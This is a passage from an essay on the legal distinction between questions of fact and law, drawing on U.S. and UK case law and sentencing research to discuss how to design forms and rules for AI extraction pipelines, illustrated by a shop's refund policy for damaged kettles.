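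Case law of this kind is good evidence about how an institution allocates questions. It shows who answers, who may overrule them and for what reasons, but it can't show how often the answers are right, so a pipeline's developer will have to get error rates from somewhere else. When a higher court affirms a finding for lack of clear error, we learn only that it was not firmly convinced of a mistake. Nor can anyone check the judge's finding against an independent record of whether Rabkin's purchase was "really" at arm's length, because none exists. Published appeals are also not a random sample, since people mostly appeal when the stakes are high or the point is arguable.

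Justice Sotomayor, writing for four justices, raised the separate problem that the label depended on a test that might be wrong. The statute treats directors and officers as insiders whether or not a deal was fair, so she found it odd that a fair deal should automatically clear someone who resembles them. She sketched an alternative test in which the court compares the buyer with the listed insiders. That comparison might involve more legal work, in which case appeals courts would decide it afresh. Under that test, Rabkin looked to her rather like an insider.

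The basic facts would have been the same, but the rule would have required a different field, which would have changed the reviewer and quite possibly the result. Developers make the same choice when they design a form, often without noticing that it is a policy choice. A shop that replaces "arrived damaged" with "differs from the product photo" makes its extractor's task easier, but it also changes which customers get refunds.

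### One question under two labels

If courts label a question as one of fact or law partly according to who ought to decide it, they could label the same question differently in different settings. This has happened in American immigration law.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020) concerned two men whom the government had ordered removed from the country after drug crimes. Years after a 90-day deadline, they asked the immigration authorities to reopen their cases, arguing that they had been diligent enough to deserve an extension. The authorities disagreed. A statute let courts review such cases only for "constitutional claims or questions of law". The appeals court decided that diligence was a question of fact, so it had no power to hear the men's claims.

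The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that applying a legal standard to settled facts is a "question of law" within the meaning of that statute. One of its reasons also applies to software. On the government's reading, the immigration board could have made its decisions almost unreviewable by stating the correct standard, however badly it then applied it. In a split pipeline, the correct standard is written in code that any auditor can read, but an audit of only the code would miss every case in which the extractor misapplied the standard while filling in a field.

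In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), the Court took the same approach to a more fact-heavy question, whether a man's removal would cause his son enough hardship for the man to be allowed to stay. As Newman reports, the Court said that a mixed question requiring close engagement with the facts is still mixed, and therefore a "question of law". Newman finds this surprising and hard to reconcile with *Lakeridge*, where the Court treated a mixed question as more factual because it required such engagement.

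The two are easier to reconcile after *Urias-Orellana et al. v. Bondi, Attorney General*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided unanimously on March 4, 2026. Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and sworn to kill the whole family, that men had threatened him after each of several moves, and that one had assaulted him. The immigration judge believed him. But under the regional appeals court's precedents, death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm", and the judge decided that these threats were not. The judge also found no well-founded fear of future persecution, since the family had lived safely for long periods away from his home town.

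The facts were undisputed and nobody challenged the legal standard, so the only issue was whether the facts met it. Under the reasoning of the two earlier cases, that is a question of law. The Court nevertheless held that appeals courts must review the agency's answer deferentially, for substantial evidence.

The reason is a provision of the statute under which "administrative findings of fact are conclusive unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled" to disagree. The family pointed out that this covers only findings of *fact*, and that persecution is a mixed question. Justice Jackson accepted that a legal standard was involved but relied on the provision's history. In a 1992 case, *INS v. Elias-Zacarias*, the Court had applied a similar older provision to the whole persecution decision, including whether the facts met the standard. Congress rewrote the law four years later using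 language close to that ruling's, and its other changes mostly restricted what courts could review, so it would be strange if this one had expanded it. Jackson added that deference made practical sense, because refugee status depends mainly on what happened to the applicant and whether the judge believes the account.

*Urias-Orellana* explains that the earlier cases interpreted a different part of the statute, which governs whether a court may review a removal order at all. That part doesn't determine how much the court must defer once it reviews the order. Whether settled facts meet a standard can therefore count as a question of law when a court decides if it may hear the case, but receive the deference due to facts when it decides who wins. This makes Newman's worry about *Wilkinson* seem overstated, particularly as *Wilkinson* itself had said that a more deferential standard might be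 appropriate.

This ruling concerns one statute and does not establish that persecution is a fact. It is relevant here because the same question received a different label only when the purpose changed. A shop could deliberately do something similar. It could let the extractor fill in "arrived damaged" as an ordinary fact, but treat the answer as a matter of policy when a customer complains, with an employee looking at the photograph and giving the model's answer no weight.

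### Weighing evidence as a question of fact

*Urias-Orellana* was unanimous largely because the statute gave the justices clear guidance. When Congress gives less guidance, the "primarily legal or factual" test can divide them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins, Secretary of Veterans Affairs* (2025) was about a rule that gives veterans the benefit of the doubt. If the evidence for and against a disability claim is in "approximate balance", the Department of Veterans Affairs has to decide for the veteran.

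Joshua Bufkin, who had served briefly in the Air Force, claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed it, two concluded that he did not have it, and a fourth thought he did but that others might disagree. The department's appeals board found one of the negative reports especially persuasive and gave no weight to letters from his wife and mother because neither woman had medical expertise. It concluded that the evidence was not in balance.

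As Justice Thomas's majority opinion describes it, the board first assigns a weight to each piece of evidence and then decides whether the evidence as a whole is approximately balanced. Everybody agreed that assigning the weights is fact-finding. The majority conceded that judging the balance is partly legal, because "approximate balance" is a legal standard, but thought it was mostly factual. It therefore told the court that hears veterans' appeals to look only for clear error.

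Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. She argued that once the weights are fixed, deciding whether the evidence balances means applying a standard to established facts. Appeals courts do that afresh when they decide whether the police had *probable cause*, meaning good enough grounds, for a search. Jackson also showed that the word "balance" raises many general questions, such as whether the evidence is balanced if two doctors testify on each side, whether it matters that one of them is the Nobel laureate who discovered the condition, and whether a doctor who examined the veteran counts for more than one who did not. The answers would be rules that courts could use in later cases, which is the mark of legal work under *Lakeridge*.

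The majority replied that probable cause is different for two reasons. It is a constitutional standard, and courts usually review those without deference, even when the question depends heavily on facts. Rulings on probable cause also build up into rules that police officers can follow, whereas a ruling on the balance of Bufkin's medical reports would give the next board very little guidance.

The majority is probably right about how the board spent its time in Bufkin's case, but developers ought to worry about Jackson's questions. If a form contains the field "evidence in approximate balance", the extractor has to assign some weight to a Nobel Prize every time it fills in the field, and nobody will know what weight it assigned or whether it assigned the same weight last week. A developer can settle some of these questions in code, for instance by having the extractor record who examined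 the claimant and having a rule assign the weight.

Newman is sceptical of the test. Applying a broad standard gives the standard a more particular meaning, which seems to him a legal task no matter how many facts the judge has to consider. He suggests that whether courts treat a question as legal or factual may depend on how much they want a clear rule. They want one for searches because the police need to know in advance what is allowed. They accept not having one for negligence, where "reasonable care under the circumstances" is about as precise as people expect the law to be, so they leave negligence to juries and rarely interfere. Newman offers this as a pattern that deserves more research, and it fits the majority's reasoning in *Bufkin*.

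British judges have also been fairly open that the line between law and fact is partly a practical matter. In *Jones v First-tier Tribunal* (2013), a man had killed himself by running into traffic, and the crash that followed badly injured a driver, Gareth Jones. Jones could get compensation only if the dead man had committed a "crime of violence". The tribunal decided that he had not, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the UK Supreme Court restored the tribunal's decision. Lord Carnwath wrote that the division between law and fact in such cases depends partly on expediency, and on which body is best equipped to decide. American and British practice thus seems much the same, although American courts more often present it as a matter of classifying the question.

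A shop can apply Newman's suggestion more easily than the Court's test. For each evaluative field, it can ask whether it wants the same answer every time. If it wants scratches treated consistently, it should write a rule about them. If it is happy for the answer to depend on the circumstances of each case, it can leave the field as it is and accept some variation.

### How far a question can be split

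Writing a rule about scratches means breaking "arrived damaged" into smaller questions, and the Supreme Court has addressed when to stop dividing a question. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a copyright dispute about software, the Court described reviewing the factual and legal parts of a mixed question separately, each under its own standard. A court needs to ask whether the remaining work is mainly legal or factual only when the question "can be reduced no further." Newman finds that phrase unclear, but the natural reading is that judges should first separate out every dispute about what happened and what the law means, then apply the *Lakeridge* test to whatever is left.

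This is a useful design method. The shop could replace "arrived damaged" with three fields: whether any part is cracked, whether the kettle leaks, and how long the longest scratch is. Its code could then count a crack, a leak, or a scratch longer than three centimetres as damage. The extractor would no longer need a standard of damage, and a customer who disagreed with the three-centimetre limit could challenge the shop's rule instead of the model's output.

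The method has two drawbacks. Each extra field is another chance of error, and the list of fields is never complete. Eventually a kettle will arrive smelling of diesel, which no field covers. The shop can then add a field for smells or a general clause about goods not being in the condition a buyer would reasonably expect. The general clause would cover the smell, but it would also put an evaluative field back on the form.

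Kagan stopped splitting at a question that still needed judgment, because courts had long managed to answer it without further rules. It seems sensible for a shop to stop at such a question too, provided it checks that its extractor can also answer without further rules. The courts relied on a shared understanding of how strangers bargain. The shop can test whether its model applies "damaged" as its staff do by having them answer the same question about the same photographs and comparing the answers.

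### Special verdicts

The court procedure closest to a split pipeline is the *special verdict*, in which the jury answers a list of factual questions and the judge applies the law to the answers to decide who wins. In the kettle case, the list might ask when the parcel arrived, what the kettle cost, whether the lid was already cracked and whether the customer cracked it. The judge would then use the answers to work out the refund.

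Newman says that this is easy when a case contains only a few factual disputes, which happens "from time to time but relatively rarely". Apparently simple questions depend on many others. Whether the defendant injured the plaintiff may depend on whether anybody saw it, how far away they stood, whether they had a clear line of sight, how much light there was, how well they remember it and whether they have a reason to distort their testimony. If each of those six questions had just two possible answers, there would be 64 combinations.

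Newman describes three ways to handle this. The judge could tell the jury in advance what the law says about every combination of facts it might find. The judge could give the jury a long questionnaire and apply the law to the answers. Or the judge could explain the law in general terms and let the jury apply it. In 1881 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, thought the first way was entirely possible. The legal scholar Francis Bohlen objected in 1924 that nobody can anticipate the "innumerable combinations of circumstances" that may arise, and concluded that a court can at best announce broad principles. The third way is therefore the common one, and it is roughly what a developer does by putting the refund policy in the prompt and letting the model decide.

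Software weakens part of Bohlen's objection because it can follow instructions for thousands of combinations, which a jury could not do. The rest still stands because the form has no question for a circumstance nobody foresaw, such as the kettle's electric shock. A jury applying a general standard could take account of it.

How well a special verdict separates fact from law depends on its questions. If the jury answers "Was the light red when the driver entered the junction?", the judge still has to apply the legal standard to that finding. "Was the driver negligent?" can go on the same form and also takes a one-word answer, but a jury that answers it has applied the legal standard itself, leaving the judge little to do except enter the result.

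## Is the line between fact and law real?

A developer who wants an extractor to report only facts needs to distinguish questions like "Was the light red?" from questions like "Was the driver negligent?" Some legal scholars think these don't differ in kind, though most people feel that they do. If those scholars are right, no question on a form would be purely factual, and it's hard to see how the form could limit a model to observing.

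### The case against the line

Pardo and Allen (2017) make the best-known version of the argument in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, first published in 2003. They consider and reject three possible differences between questions of law and questions of fact. An *ontological* difference would lie in what the questions are about, an *epistemological* one in how people find out the answers, and an *analytical* one in the concepts themselves.

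*Rethinking Legislative Facts* (Proctor, 2024) gives two examples that make the first two denials easier to accept. A jury decides whether a defendant pulled the trigger, and a judge decides whether the legislature had repealed the homicide statute the defendant is charged under. Both questions are about whether a past event happened, and people answer both by looking at evidence. Yet courts call the first a question of fact and the second a question of law.

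Thornburg points out in *Law, Facts, and Power* (2009) that even "car" is a conclusion, because the listener fills in the engine and the four wheels. "Speeding", "careless" and "negligent" are conclusions too. She thinks calling some of these fact and others law means picking an arbitrary point on a scale from specific to general.

A statement of law can also come close to a statement of fact. Proctor, in *Law and Fact in Administration* (2026), cites an example from the American tax authority's guidance, in which a salesperson called Donna Lee works set days in Bob Blue's car showroom, reports to his sales manager and earns commission. The guidance concludes that she is Bob's employee. This is a statement of law about an imaginary person, but if a real Donna went to court, the same sentence would be the conclusion in her case.

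Pardo and Allen think that the labels "law" and "fact" allocate the authority to decide, for practical reasons. Three factors drive the allocation:

- the relationship between judge and jury
- the conventional meanings of the two words
- whether the matter is of general importance or highly specific to one situation

The case law gives a good deal of support to those who doubt the distinction. *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice* (Nunn, 2021) describes Ronald Barbour, who drove to Washington in 1994 to kill the President. Secret Service agents got a confession from him by promising mental health treatment, and the next day he agreed to let them search his apartment and car. The appeals court called the voluntariness of consent to a search a question of fact. Two sentences later it called the voluntariness of a confession a question of law, as *Miller v. Fenton* required. The court did not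 explain the difference, and it's hard to believe that the two questions differ in kind.

Thornburg adds that the amount of compensatory damages is a question of fact, while the excessiveness of punitive damages is a question of law. She also describes *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), in which the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to disregard mere conclusions in a plaintiff's complaint. Five justices classified the claim that the Attorney General had been the "principal architect" of a discriminatory policy as a conclusion, but the claim that he had approved a policy of restrictive detention as a factual allegation. The other four disagreed. This is weaker evidence than Barbour's case, because judges can split on a borderline example even if many other examples are clear.

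Nunn accepts much of this and explains the labels more specifically, arguing that courts usually call an issue one of law or fact because only a particular decision maker could legitimately decide it. Nunn wants courts to say so openly and assign each issue to whichever decision maker would make the process fairest.

### What the replies save

*Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law*, a 2004 reply, grants that Pardo and Allen are right as a matter of general legal philosophy, but argues that judges use the labels with a basic consistency that the critique leaves unexplained. It suggests that a question is one of fact if it survives the court's initial screening and calls for inductive inference about the events in dispute, meaning reasoning from the evidence to what probably happened. All other questions are questions of law. The screening condition is awkward because it lets the judge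 decide which questions can count as factual. The inference condition is close to what people seem to mean when they want an extractor to "only observe".

Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, complains that the pragmatic account doesn't help anyone understand the distinction between fact and law. Sevelin prefers to distinguish legal facts from non-legal facts, an idea Pardo and Allen had mentioned in passing. This works rather well for the shop, where the scratch is a fact about the kettle and any policy of refunding scratched kettles is a fact about the shop. An extractor that sees only the customer's message and photograph has evidence about the kettle but none about the shop, so it has to guess the shop's standard or borrow one from its training data.

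Smith (2009), in *The Analytic Distinction between Questions of Fact and Questions of Law*, attacks the pragmatic account more directly. If courts step in whenever they are better placed than an official to answer a question, something must make them better placed, and Smith thinks it must in the end be that the question is one of law. That seems too quick. A trial judge who watched a witness testify is better placed to decide whether the witness lied, and we can explain why without a theory of law and fact. Smith must also answer the High Court of Australia, which said in 1996 that nobody had yet formulated a satisfactory test for distinguishing fact from law in all cases.

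Newman's *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* makes the more modest claim that the two parts of a mixed question stay distinct. This is compatible with most of what Pardo and Allen argue. A judge can ask what happened and then whether that is enough to meet the legal standard, even if a philosopher would describe both as questions about the world.

Proctor looks more closely at applying the law to the facts, which is sometimes mechanical. If the law gives extra pay to every reservist who serves during a national emergency, and Petty Officer Feliciano did so, he gets the pay. But if "adjacent" can be defined only as near or contiguous, somebody has to judge whether a point five miles from a forty-mile railway is adjacent to it. In the 2024 article, Proctor argues that such a judgment can include a view of how things *should* be, which makes it different in kind from a statement of the law or of what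 happened.

Scholars disagree about what to call this step. Newman thinks it is legal work. Proctor favours a "formalist" approach, in which law ends where the decision maker can no longer claim to be describing a rule that a lawmaker made, and any judgment beyond that point belongs to the fact-finder. Proctor reports that Jeffrey Pojanowski would call it policy. Pardo and Allen apparently regard even a finding of negligence as factual. Simon (2023), in *Value judgments in judicial reasoning, and the instability of the fact-law distinction*, connects the trouble with the line to judges' value judgments.

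Pardo and Allen seem to be right about the labels "fact" and "law." Proctor largely agrees, and describes the formalist line as a theory of authority rather than of knowledge. But a shop needs to know which fields require the extractor to apply a standard, and it doesn't have to decide whether "damaged" is fact or law to find out. The argument about labels doesn't show that extraction never involves applying a standard.

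### Writing a rule for every case

A shop could avoid leaving any standard to its extractor if it could say in advance how the policy applies to every kettle. Holmes and Bohlen, writing about jury instructions, disagreed about whether anyone can do this. Holmes thought a judge could cover every set of facts, while Bohlen (1924), in *Mixed Questions of Law and Fact*, thought there were too many to foresee.

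Holmes and Bohlen were discussing slightly different tasks. Holmes's judge writes instructions for one trial, after hearing the evidence, and has to cover only the versions of events that this jury could believe. Bohlen was thinking of all future cases. A developer is in Bohlen's position because they must have the form ready before the first customer complains.

Holmes also hoped that general rules would develop over time. He argued that when the same situation recurs, judges should learn from the verdicts and replace the vague question with a precise one. In ordinary cases, the rule of the road had already replaced "Was the driver negligent?" with "Which side of the road was he on?" Holmes saw leaving the standard to a jury as a temporary arrangement that a court could end once it felt competent to decide.

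Holmes wrote such a rule himself as a Supreme Court justice in 1927. It required a driver approaching a railway crossing without a clear view to stop, get out and look. Green discussed the decision almost immediately in *The Negligence Issue*. He saw "tremendous value" in such rules because they describe the required conduct and let courts deal quickly with recurring cases. But he suspected that this one was already out of date, and that railways should perhaps pay for bridges or watchmen instead. He also noted that so many situations arise at crossings that courts often fail to follow their own hard and fast rules.

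Green mocked the idea of a complete rule by drafting one. His imaginary judge tells the jury to find for the plaintiff if the defendant has an IQ above 90, a visual reaction time of 0.22 seconds, a score over 70 in mechanical abilities and at least a C in caution, and failed to act accordingly. Real judges ask what a "man of ordinary prudence" would have done, and Green calls this man "a mere figure of speech". Asking a model whether a reasonable shopkeeper would call the kettle damaged relies on the same figure of speech, which sounds like a standard but leaves the model to supply the content.

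The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation of why careful drafting doesn't solve this. His example, from 1958, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car is unclear, and no further facts about the roller skates would settle the question. General words have a core of settled uses and a fringe where people who know the language can reasonably differ. Hart later called this feature *open texture*.

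Hart traced the problem to two limits on rule-makers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, which was Bohlen's point, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park was probably thinking about noise and danger, and had never weighed the peace of the park against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When a toy car turns up, somebody has to make that choice for the first time, and if the field on the form is "vehicle: true or false", the extractor makes it.

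### A test for fields

These arguments suggest testing any field on a form by asking whether two people who agree on everything that happened could still disagree about its value. If they could, filling in the field requires a standard that the form doesn't state.

The reasoning is the same as in the U.S. Supreme Court's definition of a mixed question, which assumes that the facts are settled. Once both people accept the same account of events, any disagreement must come from what the field means or how it applies. The account has to avoid the field's own word, because two people who agree that the kettle "was damaged" can hardly disagree about the field "arrived damaged".

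A field can pass even if it is very hard to fill in. People may argue for hours about whether the customer dropped the kettle, but they would stop if they watched the same clear recording. A field can also fail even if it uses plain English. In 1971 a man called Brutus disrupted a Wimbledon tennis match to protest against apartheid, and the courts had to decide whether his behaviour was "insulting". Smith explains that courts tend to treat the ordinary meaning of an ordinary word as a question of fact. But two spectators who saw the whole protest from neighbouring seats could still have disagreed about whether it was insulting.

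Each of the four refund fields can produce a disagreement of this sort:

| Field | What both people accept | What they may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | The carrier left the parcel with a neighbour on Monday, and the customer collected it on Thursday | Monday or Thursday |
| Price | The kettle cost $210, and the customer used a $15 voucher | $210 or $195 |
| Arrived damaged | There was a two-centimetre scratch on the underside | Whether that is damage |
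| Damaged by customer | The lid arrived with a hairline crack and broke when the customer shut it | Who damaged it |

So the date and the price are not perfectly factual either, and the voucher could determine whether the claim is under the $200 limit. Thornburg would have predicted this. The fields differ in how often the problem comes up and how easily the shop can fix it. The shop could fix the first two with one sentence each, defining the delivery date as the date of the carrier's scan at the customer's address and the price as what the customer paid for the item, but no single sentence would do the same for damage.

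The shop can turn the test into a measurement by giving several employees the same written descriptions of kettles, without photographs, and counting how often they disagree about "arrived damaged". It can then repeat the exercise with photographs of similar kettles. Disagreement over the descriptions comes mainly from the standard, and any extra disagreement over the photographs comes mainly from what people see. If the employees already disagree about a fifth of the descriptions, a better model won't help much, because the shop has no agreed answer for the model to match on those kettles.

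Another option is to make the standard itself a fact. Bohlen (1935), in *Old Phrases and New Facts*, argues that whether someone acted reasonably is not a question of fact "in any true sense", and that juries who answer it often make law for the case before them. But he concedes that it might be a question of fact if "reasonable" meant whatever the average man does. Courts have rightly rejected that definition, because average behaviour can be careless. A shop has less at stake and could define "damaged" as whatever most of its returns staff would call damaged. The extractor would then be predicting how the staff would vote, and the shop could check the prediction by holding a vote. But under this definition the staff could never be wrong as a group, even if they were being unfair to customers.

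### Replacing "damaged" with narrower fields

The more usual remedy is to break the evaluative field up, as in the earlier version with cracks, leaks and scratches. Suppose that the shop asks for just two narrower values and lets its code draw the conclusion:

```
arrived damaged =  longest crack on arrival > 1 cm
               or  does not switch on when it arrives
```

Researchers on AI and law recognize this extra step. *Statement Types in Legal Argument*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, sets out the stages between evidence and verdict, and derives the facts a court accepts for legal purposes from facts about the world. Here the length of the crack is a fact about the world, and the two lines of code derive "damaged" from it.

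The new fields do much better on the test. Two people who agree that a crack measures 14 millimetres will agree that it is longer than a centimetre. An auditor who has the kettle can check the finding with a ruler, and the extractor's error rate on the field is now well defined. If the form records the length, rather than just whether it exceeds a centimetre, the shop can also re-run last year's claims with a limit of two centimetres to see who would have lost a refund.

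However, whoever typed "1 cm" still made a judgment about what counts as damage, and it applies to every future kettle. Proctor describes the same thing in American securities law. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court gave people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, the right to a jury. But two of the three anti-fraud provisions in the case came from the regulator's own regulations. If a regulation specifies what counts as deceptive, Proctor argues, it may settle something that the jury would otherwise have decided.

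In the shop, a programmer who needed a number may have answered part of the question in advance by choosing how long a crack must be to count as damage. The usual checks won't reveal a bad choice. An 8-millimetre crack right through the spout makes a kettle useless, but if the threshold is higher, the result will be a refusal even when the extractor measures the crack perfectly. An audit that compares findings with kettles will record a success, because the finding is true and the code runs correctly. When a model judged "damaged" itself and got it wrong, an auditor could at least find the wrong value.

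Some faulty kettles will fall outside both fields, like the one that smelled of diesel. A kettle that switches on normally but never switches itself off would count as undamaged, although it is dangerous. The fields can also count a sound kettle as damaged, such as one that won't switch on in the customer's kitchen because it has a foreign plug. The fields still have open texture too, because two 6-millimetre cracks that meet at a corner could be counted as one crack or two.

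A narrower field may also be harder to fill in from the evidence. A photograph can't show that a kettle doesn't switch on, so the extractor has to rely on the customer's word. No one can reliably measure a centimetre in a close-up with nothing to show the scale. The original field was vague and had no agreed answer, but a model could often fill it in by looking at the picture. The narrower questions have answers, but the shop may need to ask customers for more evidence, such as a short video and a photo with a coin next to the crack.

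Using narrow fields also has mixed effects on error rates. In the invented figures used earlier, the extractor called an undamaged kettle damaged 8% of the time. Suppose it wrongly marks each of the two narrow fields true 4% of the time, independently. Because the code joins the fields with "or", an undamaged kettle still counts as damaged in 1 − 0.96², or about 8%, of cases, so the shop is no better protected against false claims. Honest customers do benefit. If the extractor also misses 4% of long cracks, a kettle whose only defect is a long crack counts as undamaged in 0.04 × 0.96, or just under 4%, of cases, instead of 8%.

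Narrowing seems worth doing only for the defects that turn up every week. The shop's code could approve claims with a long crack, refuse those where the kettle works and has no visible mark, and send the rest to an employee. Holmes gave the jury roughly the same job of deciding borderline cases until the court had learned enough from them to write a rule. A developer who picks a limit on the first day has no decisions to learn from. After a few hundred recorded cases, the shop may find that its staff always refund cracks in the spout, whatever their length, and can add a field for that.

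Holmes expected this to work badly where standards change quickly, as in some questions of medical treatment. A shop that sells the same three kettles for years could probably move most of its judgment into code. An online marketplace that lists thousands of new products a week would always have many cases for its employees to judge.

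## What happens to fact-finding when the finder knows the rule

If a shop counts a scratch as damage only when it is longer than three centimetres, the employee who fills in the form no longer decides what counts as damage. But the employee may still have an opinion about who deserves a refund. An employee who feels sorry for a customer can measure a 28-millimetre scratch generously, as just over three centimetres, and the customer will get the refund.

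The best evidence on how often fact-finders do this comes from American criminal courts. Since 1987, federal guidelines have tied prison sentences to particular findings, such as the weight of the drugs. The lawyers who argue about those findings know how each one will affect the sentence.

### Bargaining over facts

Before the reform, a federal judge could give a bank robber any prison term up to 20 years. Congress saw that similar offenders were getting very different sentences and set up a commission to write guidelines. Judges then had to work out a sentencing range from the details of the offence and the offender's record. The top of the range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever was greater. A judge needed a good reason to give a sentence outside the range.

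However, about 85% of federal convictions came from guilty pleas, which lawyers negotiate. The encyclopedia entry *Guilty Plea* describes one method, *fact bargaining*, in which the prosecutor agrees not to contest the defendant's version of events, or not to tell the court about something that would make the crime look worse. This is most likely when the omitted fact would trigger a mandatory minimum, a sentence the judge normally can't go below. For example, if both lawyers think five years is enough, but mentioning a gun would raise the sentence to eight, they can leave out the gun.

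*Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Schulhofer and Nagel, 1989) studied four federal districts during the first 15 months of the guidelines, mainly through interviews. Lawyers complied in most cases, but in a minority they got around the guidelines by bargaining over facts, charges, dates or the factors that the guidelines counted. The districts were not a random sample, and the article describes its data as exploratory. The same two researchers later estimated that 20–35% of cases involved some kind of circumvention, according to *Booker Circumvention?* (Lynch, 2019). That figure includes much more than altered facts. Circumvention was more common where the guidelines required sentences far from what local courts had been used to, as we would expect if lawyers worked backwards from an outcome they had in mind.

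The commission had anticipated part of this. It told judges to count a defendant's actual conduct, including uncharged conduct, so that prosecutors couldn't determine the sentence by choosing the charge. But that instruction also gave lawyers more reason to bargain over what the conduct had been.

Minnesota's experience with sentencing guidelines gives a rough idea of how much discretion shifts elsewhere when a rule restricts it in one place. Schulhofer and Nagel report that between 1978 and 1982, bargains over the sentence fell from 60% to 26% of cases, while bargains over the charge rose from 21% to 31%. Even if every extra charge bargain replaced a sentence bargain, that would account for only 10 points of the 34-point fall. The results also depended on local prosecutors. Little changed in the state's largest county, but in the second largest, sentence bargaining almost disappeared and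 charge bargaining tripled.

### The 280-gram threshold

Interviews can show that lawyers adjust facts, but they are a poor measure of how often. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, used a change in the law instead. The threshold for a ten-year minimum sentence in federal crack cocaine trafficking cases was 50 grams until August 2010, when the Fair Sentencing Act raised it to 280 grams. If recorded weights only described what defendants had done, the new threshold should not have changed how many cases fell just above 280 grams.

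Tuttle examined 50,273 federal crack-cocaine cases from 1999 to 2015. The share with a recorded weight between 280 and 290 grams rose from 0.5% before the change to 3.8% afterwards. The increase was more than two and a half times as large for Black and Hispanic defendants as for white defendants.

A field can require a number in grams and still leave its finder a lot of room to adjust that number. In drug cases, the weight that counts legally is the amount the defendant was responsible for trafficking, which can be far more than the police seized. Prosecutors can use informants' testimony about earlier sales, or attribute the drugs of a whole conspiracy to each member. When the seized amount doesn't reflect the scale of the offence, the court has to "approximate the quantity".

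The cluster has several possible innocent explanations. StatsChat (2020), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that 280 grams is about ten ounces, a round number. That could explain why dealers carry that amount, but not why they started in 2011. Dealers who knew about the new threshold would have wanted to stay below it. Tuttle also found no cluster at 280 grams in records of drug seizures, and no rise in drug use or selling in surveys. Local police might have begun sending their biggest cases to federal court, but Florida's state records show no change in the share of heavy cases, even though the cluster grew in the federal courts there.

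Most of the cases in the new cluster seem to have been moved up from lower weights, rather than down out of leniency. A lenient prosecutor with a 400-gram case might agree to write down 280 in return for a guilty plea, but that should have made cases above 290 grams rarer, and they became slightly more common. The share of cases between 50 and 280 grams fell by enough to account for about 80% of the cluster (confidence interval 48% to 114%). The cluster also grew more among cases that went to trial, by 6.7 percentage points, although those defendants had made no deal.

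The same cluster appears in the prosecutors' own case files. Tuttle attributes it to roughly 30% of prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010. Up to half of that 30% had just one case in the cluster, so some may have been counted by chance, but two methods that correct for this gave similar shares, from 22% to 30%. Prosecutors with cases at 280 grams also had more cases at 28 grams, the new threshold for a five-year minimum, and at 50 grams under the old law. The pattern continued when prosecutors moved to another district. Judges showed no such consistency across thresholds.

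The old weights may have been too low, which is harder to rule out. Before 2010, a prosecutor with proof of 60 grams could already get a ten-year minimum sentence and had little reason to look for more. Under the new law, the same prosecutor might have looked for more, truthfully documented 280 grams and stopped.

Tuttle's best reply draws on what happened after *Alleyne v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2013. Until then, a judge could find the weight if it was more likely than not. The ruling required that, in cases that go to trial, a jury find it beyond a reasonable doubt. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280–290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016, which suggests that some of the earlier weights would not have convinced a jury. But the estimate of a sudden drop at the time of the ruling is imprecise, at about 15 percentage points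 with a standard error of 9, and it is no longer distinguishable from zero when Tuttle looks only at the 60 days on either side. That August, the Attorney General also told prosecutors to go easier on some low-level defendants, though more than two thirds of those in the cluster had criminal records too long to benefit.

So harder work by honest prosecutors may explain part of the cluster. For someone designing a pipeline, this matters less than it does for the defendants. Under either explanation, the recorded weight depended on where the law put the threshold. The formula for a split pipeline, R(E(x)), assumes that the extractor E sees only the evidence x. If the finder also responds to the rule, the decision is really

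R(E(x, R))

and a change to R changes the findings too. This makes it less useful for a shop to re-run last year's claims under a new limit. Anyone who had applied the 280-gram threshold to the weights recorded before 2010 would have predicted almost no cases just above it.

The rule still largely achieved its purpose. Tuttle estimates that the Fair Sentencing Act shortened crack-cocaine sentences by 1.3 years on average, and over 96% of cases were outside the cluster. The harm fell on a small group. After 2010, defendants with a recorded weight of 270–280 grams got 9.6 years on average, while those with 280–290 grams got 11.4.

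### Equal treatment of unequal findings

The racial gap in the cluster shows how a fixed rule can make an unfair process look fair, since the rule never mentioned race. Before 2010, recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams had nearly the same distribution for white defendants as for Black and Hispanic ones, so differences in how much they sold don't easily explain the later gap. The gap also remained when Tuttle compared defendants with similar education or criminal records. It was larger in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur, which Tuttle treats as suggestive evidence of prejudice, though a correlation across states can't show what any particular prosecutor was thinking.

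Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, explain why researchers often miss such gaps. Many studies compare defendants with the same "presumptive sentence", the one the guidelines recommend for the case. But that recommendation already depends on charging, bargaining and fact-finding, so the comparison leaves out any unfairness in those steps.

In a split pipeline, code applies the rule, so an auditor who compares refunds among customers with the same findings will find no disparity, even if the extractor reports damage more readily for customers who write fluent English. To detect this bias, the auditor must have somebody label the photographs without seeing the messages.

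### What people saw in a police chase

Prosecutors have careers to think about and a side to take. People who watch a video for a survey have much less at stake, but they can still disagree about what it shows.

In 2001 police clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone, and he refused to stop. After a chase of about seven minutes, Officer Timothy Scott rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed. He sued, and in *Scott v. Harris* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled against him without letting the case go to a jury. Eight of the nine justices thought that footage from the police cars left no room for reasonable disagreement about the danger, but Justice Stevens thought the same footage supported Harris.

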